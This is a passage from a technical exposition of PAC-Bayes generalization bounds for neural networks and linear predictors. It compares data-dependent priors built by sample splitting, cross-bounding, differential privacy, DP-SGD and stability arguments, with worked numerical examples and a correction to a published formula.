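Nobody can compute the average posterior for real networks, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated its centre by training a second network on the m examples alone. Both networks started from the same random weights and processed the same m examples first, in the same order. This made the final weights much easier to predict, which suggests that most of the variability in stochastic gradient descent arises early in training. The squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by n − m, was smallest when the prior used more than 20% of the data for a fully connected network on MNIST, and under 10% for LeNet-5.

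They also tried completing the second network's training set with fresh examples, which gives an unbiased estimate of the ideal centre. Once the prior used 40% of the original data, the fresh examples no longer brought it closer to the trained weights.

For all three combinations of network and data set, the best bounds, including the 11% bound on MNIST, came from priors that used some data. The bounds were looser when training continued to a lower training error, probably because the extra steps moved the weights in ways that the second network could not predict.

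In another experiment, the posterior was trained to minimize the bound itself. Test errors and bounds then fell as more data was used for the prior, up to about 90% of the data. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 network with 269,722 weights reached a bound of about 23% and a test error of about 20%. With ordinary training, the same network had an error of about 16%.

With such a split, the bound is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. Training the prior on 90% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 5,000 for the bound. An error of 20% on these and a bound of 23% imply that the divergence between the posterior and the prior is at most a few nats, so the posterior has hardly moved from the prior. A predictor trained without those 5,000 images and wrong on 20% of them would have a test-set bound of 21.4%, without using PAC-Bayes.

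In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) object that a bound obtained by splitting the sample does not analyse the training that produced the prior, so it can't explain why the prior did not overfit. This is a problem for someone who wants to understand generalization, but the guarantee is still valid.

### Using both halves in turn

With a single split, the examples that train the prior are not used to measure the error. A cross-bounding certificate instead uses each half of the sample to build the prior for the other half. In *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) credit this approach to Mhammedi and colleagues (2019) and apply it to weighted votes among classifiers, such as the trees of a random forest.

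Their prior and posterior are distributions over the voting weights. The first half of the sample trains one set of classifiers and a prior for the second half, and the second half does the same for the first. The learner then draws one vector of voting weights from each posterior and keeps it, which gives two fixed votes with true errors R₁ and R₂. Because each vote is a single draw, the logarithm of the density ratio at that draw, D₁ or D₂, takes the place of the KL divergence. For halves of sizes n₁ and n₂ and a number τ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1−δ,

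kl(τR̂₁ + (1−τ)R̂₂ ‖ τR₁ + (1−τ)R₂) ≤ (τ/n₁)[D₁ + ln(4√n₁/δ)] + ((1−τ)/n₂)[D₂ + ln(4√n₂/δ)]

The proof applies the ordinary argument to each half with failure probability δ/2 and combines the results with a union bound, which adds ln 2 nats to each bracket.

The right-hand side is the weighted average of two half-sample penalties, so using both halves does not make the penalty smaller, but it lets every example help both to train a prior and to measure an error. The theorem bounds the error of a mixture that chooses between the two votes at random for each input, using the first with probability τ. With τ = ½, either vote alone could have up to twice that error.

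### Differentially private priors

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) showed that Entropy-SGD, a popular training method, in effect minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound over the prior (*Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*). The method lets the prior depend on every training example without restriction. Available implementations quickly reached zero training error on random labels.

Their remedy was differential privacy, a condition designed to protect individuals in a data set. A randomized algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Here the output is the prior, P_S, and privacy makes it reflect the distribution rather than the particular sample.

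The new step in the proof compares the real sample S with a fresh sample S′ that is independent of P_S. The ordinary theorem applies to P_S and S′, so the bound fails on S′ with probability at most any chosen δ′. The **max-information** κ, with slack β, limits how much more likely a failure is on the real sample:

P(failure on S) ≤ e^κ · P(failure on S′) + β

Setting β = δ/2 and δ′ = e^(−κ)δ/2 makes the total δ. The numerator of the bound becomes KL(Q‖P_S) + κ + ln(4√n/δ), so κ adds to the divergence as ln M does for a grid of M equally weighted priors.

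Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had shown in 2015 that an ε-private algorithm has κ ≤ nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2). Substituting this gives the theorem in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, which holds with probability at least 1−δ for all Q at once:

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the privacy terms are 2 nats at ε = 0.01, 65 at ε = 0.1 and about 5,150 at ε = 1. In the running example, a private centre with ε = 0.1 improves the bound if it reduces the squared distance from 40 to below about 34, whereas a half-and-half split has to reduce it to about 12. But a private algorithm must randomize its output, and with many weights this randomness can move the centre away from the trained network.

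One way to get a private centre is to draw a single weight vector from a Gibbs posterior with parameter τ. For losses between 0 and 1, this draw is ε-private with ε = 2τ/n, so with 10,000 examples and ε = 0.1, τ can be 500. Nobody can sample exactly from such a distribution for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise whose output approaches the Gibbs posterior. They proved that a centre close enough to a private one still gives a valid bound, with an extra term that depends on the distance between them. This distance is unknown in practice, so they assumed for their numerical results that the algorithm had nearly converged.

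On MNIST, they drew the centre with τ = 1,000 and then ran a second stage with a higher τ to get the posterior. With τ = 3,000 in the second stage, the test error was 0.12 and the bound was 0.21. With τ = 30,000, the test error fell to 0.07 but the bound rose to 0.35, and with τ = 100,000 they were 0.06 and 0.65. A 2013 bound by Guy Lever and colleagues, which uses a Gibbs prior based on the true error, gave 0.26 at τ = 3,000 and was vacuous at the two higher values. Its penalty depends only on τ, n and δ, so it has to be large enough to cover random labels even when the actual labels are easy to learn.

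### Priors from private gradient descent

Lampert and colleagues removed the assumption of convergence by analysing an algorithm used in practice, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it limits the length of each example's gradient to a fixed maximum, sums the gradients in the batch and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. DP-SGD satisfies a weaker condition, (ε, δ_DP)-privacy, which allows the probability of a set of outputs to rise by an additional δ_DP.

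They proved that this condition gives a finite limit on κ only if β is at least nδ_DP. An algorithm that reveals each example with probability δ_DP satisfies the condition, and revealing even one example can make the dependence on the sample unbounded. For a finite limit with 50,000 examples and β = 0.025, δ_DP can therefore be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. When δ_DP is zero, their result improves the older one to κ ≤ nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/β)/2). At ε = 0.1 in the running example, the limit on κ falls from 65 nats to 26.

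For DP-SGD that goes through the data once, in T batches of m examples, they bound κ directly from the settings of the algorithm. Let s be the noise multiplier, meaning the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate divided by the maximum gradient length, and write ν = m/(4s²) and L = ln(1/β). Then

κ ≤ 4Tν + 2(ν + √(ν² + ν))L + 2√((4ν² + 2ν)TL)

For ten batches of 1,000 examples and β = 0.025, the penalty is 57 nats with s = 20 and 800 nats with s = 5. The smaller penalty requires a lot of noise. With s = 20 and 1,000 weights, the noise added at each step typically has a length about 630 times the maximum gradient length, while the sum of the batch's 1,000 gradients is at most 1,000 times that maximum.

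Their best results came from DP-SGD with randomly drawn batches and several passes through the data. For this they used a more general theorem based on Rényi differential privacy. They centred a Gaussian prior on the private network and then trained the posterior to minimize the bound on the same sample. The table compares this prior with one that uses no data.

| Data set | Weights | Bound, data-free prior | Bound, private prior | Training error, private prior | κ, in nats |
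|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 32.5% | 23.3% | 14.4% | 1,224 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,946 | 73.8% | 71.6% | 53.4% | 757 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 million | vacuous | 78.2% | 62.9% | 342 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | vacuous | 75.7% | 64.8% | 757 |

On MNIST, the numerator of the bound was about 8,200 nats with the data-free prior and 1,500 with the private one. Most of the 1,500 nats came from the privacy penalty, and the divergence was under 300. The CIFAR-10 bounds are weak, though better than the 90% error of guessing among ten classes. Much of the weakness comes from the training errors, which are high because the penalty limits how far the posterior can move from a prior trained with heavy noise. According to Lampert and colleagues, the bounds for the two large networks are the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of that size trained with a practical algorithm, without compression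 or data splitting.

These certificates are much looser than the 11% and 23% from sample splitting, but the problem is harder because all the examples that trained the prior also count towards the training error in the bound.

### Bounding the exponential moment directly

Privacy is one way to control the exponential moment ξ in the general theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues. The theorem holds for any convex function F of the true and training errors, including n · kl, and ξ is the average of e^F over samples and over predictors drawn from P_S.

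They found a limit on ξ for a prior that is itself a Gibbs posterior, with a parameter γ fixed in advance. Changing one example changes this prior only slightly, which keeps ξ small when F is √n times the difference between the errors. With probability at least 1−δ,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (1/√n) [ KL(Q‖P_S) + 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + ln((1+√e)/δ) ]

For n = 10,000, γ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 10 percentage points when Q equals the prior. Each nat of divergence adds another point, so the bound is useful only for posteriors very close to the prior. A divergence of 805 nats would make the bound vacuous.

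*Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (Maurer, 2024) gives a simpler way to limit ξ. The prior has density e^(H(h,S)), and H̄(h) is the average of H(h,S) over samples S for a fixed predictor h. Then e^(H̄(h)) does not depend on S, and its total mass is at most 1 by Jensen's inequality, so it can replace the prior when the proof exchanges the two averages. This leaves a correction factor e^(H−H̄), which stays close to 1 on average if no example has much effect on H. For a predictor drawn once from the Gibbs prior above, the method reduces the 10 points to 2.2.

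The same method covers a Gaussian prior centred on the output of a stable training algorithm. Let A(S) be the weight vector that the algorithm returns, and let c be the furthest it can move when one example changes. Let V be the average squared distance between A(S) and its mean over samples. If the prior has centre A(S) and variance σ_P², with n > 8 and 12nc² ≤ σ_P², then with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once,

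kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (2KL(Q‖P_S) + 6V/σ_P² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n

The algorithm needs no added noise. Because V is at most nc², the stability condition keeps the term 6V/σ_P² below half a nat. Using the data loosens the bound mainly through the factor of 2 on the divergence. This factor arises because Maurer separates the training error from the correction factor with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which leaves only half of n · kl in the exponent. In the running example, the squared distance from the new centre to the trained weights would have to be at most about 12, the same as for a half-and-half split.

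The stability condition is strict. With 10,000 examples and a prior variance of 0.02, replacing one example must not move the weight vector by more than 0.0004. In the running example, training moves it by 6.3. Strongly regularized methods such as support vector machines can meet such conditions, because c shrinks like 1/n. For deep networks, Lampert and colleagues note that tight limits on the sensitivity of the whole training process are typically unknown.

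### A bound that holds on every sample

Rivasplata and colleagues' third case, which has no failure probability, concerns linear predictors w·x with the unbounded square loss ½(w·x − y)². The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/(γa), where γ and a are positive.

The loss is quadratic in w, so R(w) − R̂(w) is too, and the average of e^(γ(R−R̂)) under a Gaussian has an exact formula. The proof can therefore stop after the change of measure, before Markov's inequality introduces δ.

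Let C be the average of the matrix xxᵀ over the distribution, Ĉ its average over the sample, and μ_1, …, μ_k the eigenvalues of Ĉ − C. If a + μ_i is positive for every i, then for all Q

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + M + KL(Q‖P)/γ + (1/(2γ)) Σ ln(a/(a + μ_i))

where M is the maximum over w of R(w) − R̂(w) − a‖w‖²/2.

The published formula differs from this one in two places and can fail as printed. First, it uses the smallest possible true error, min R(w), instead of M, because the derivation takes a minimum where the Gaussian integral gives a maximum. Suppose there is one weight, the labels are exactly 10x, and the sample average of x² is 0.1 below its true value. With γ = a = 1 and Q = P, the true error exceeds the training error by 5.05. The published formula allows a difference of only 0.05, while the version with M allows 5.61. Second, the published formula uses the differences between the ordered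 eigenvalues of Ĉ and C instead of the eigenvalues of Ĉ − C. These are equal only in special cases, such as when the two matrices have the same eigenvectors.

Neither correction affects the point about selection. Every candidate bound has a failure probability of zero, so, as Rivasplata and colleagues conclude, the learner can pick the best a from a countable list without increasing the failure probability. The learner can also choose any suitable a outside the list, because the inequality holds for each sample separately.

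However, the learner can't compute the right-hand side, since M and the μ_i depend on the unknown distribution. A computable version needs bounds on these quantities, which hold only with high probability. A bound on how far Ĉ can be from C covers the logarithmic term for all values of a at once, so that term would still not need a grid.

### Combining a data-dependent centre with a grid

The methods that move the prior's centre don't set its variance. Choosing the variance from a grid adds little to the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues combined a grid with sample splitting, using 12 prior variances, each about three times the one before. With equal weights, the union bound adds ln 12, or 2.5 nats, to the numerator, which is divided by n − m because of the split. The union bound must also cover any other choices that affect the prior or the split, such as how long to train the second network.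 Trying ten values of m and keeping the one with the best bound adds another 2.3 nats.

The private algorithm could also choose the variance of a private prior, but that would use up some of a very small privacy budget. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* therefore keeps the covariance fixed and chooses only the centre privately. A grid can supply the variance, adding its usual term to the bound. Given the private centre, the grid theorem holds on a fresh sample for all the listed variances at once, and the max-information step extends this guarantee to the real sample. The bound includes κ only once, however many variances are on the list, and a grid of 156 variances adds 5 nats.

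With Maurer's theorem the same grid adds 10 nats, because the confidence term is 2 ln(1/δ). Every variance on the grid must also satisfy the stability condition, which sets a lower limit on the variance. A grid therefore cannot help when the best prior is narrower than the training algorithm's stability allows.
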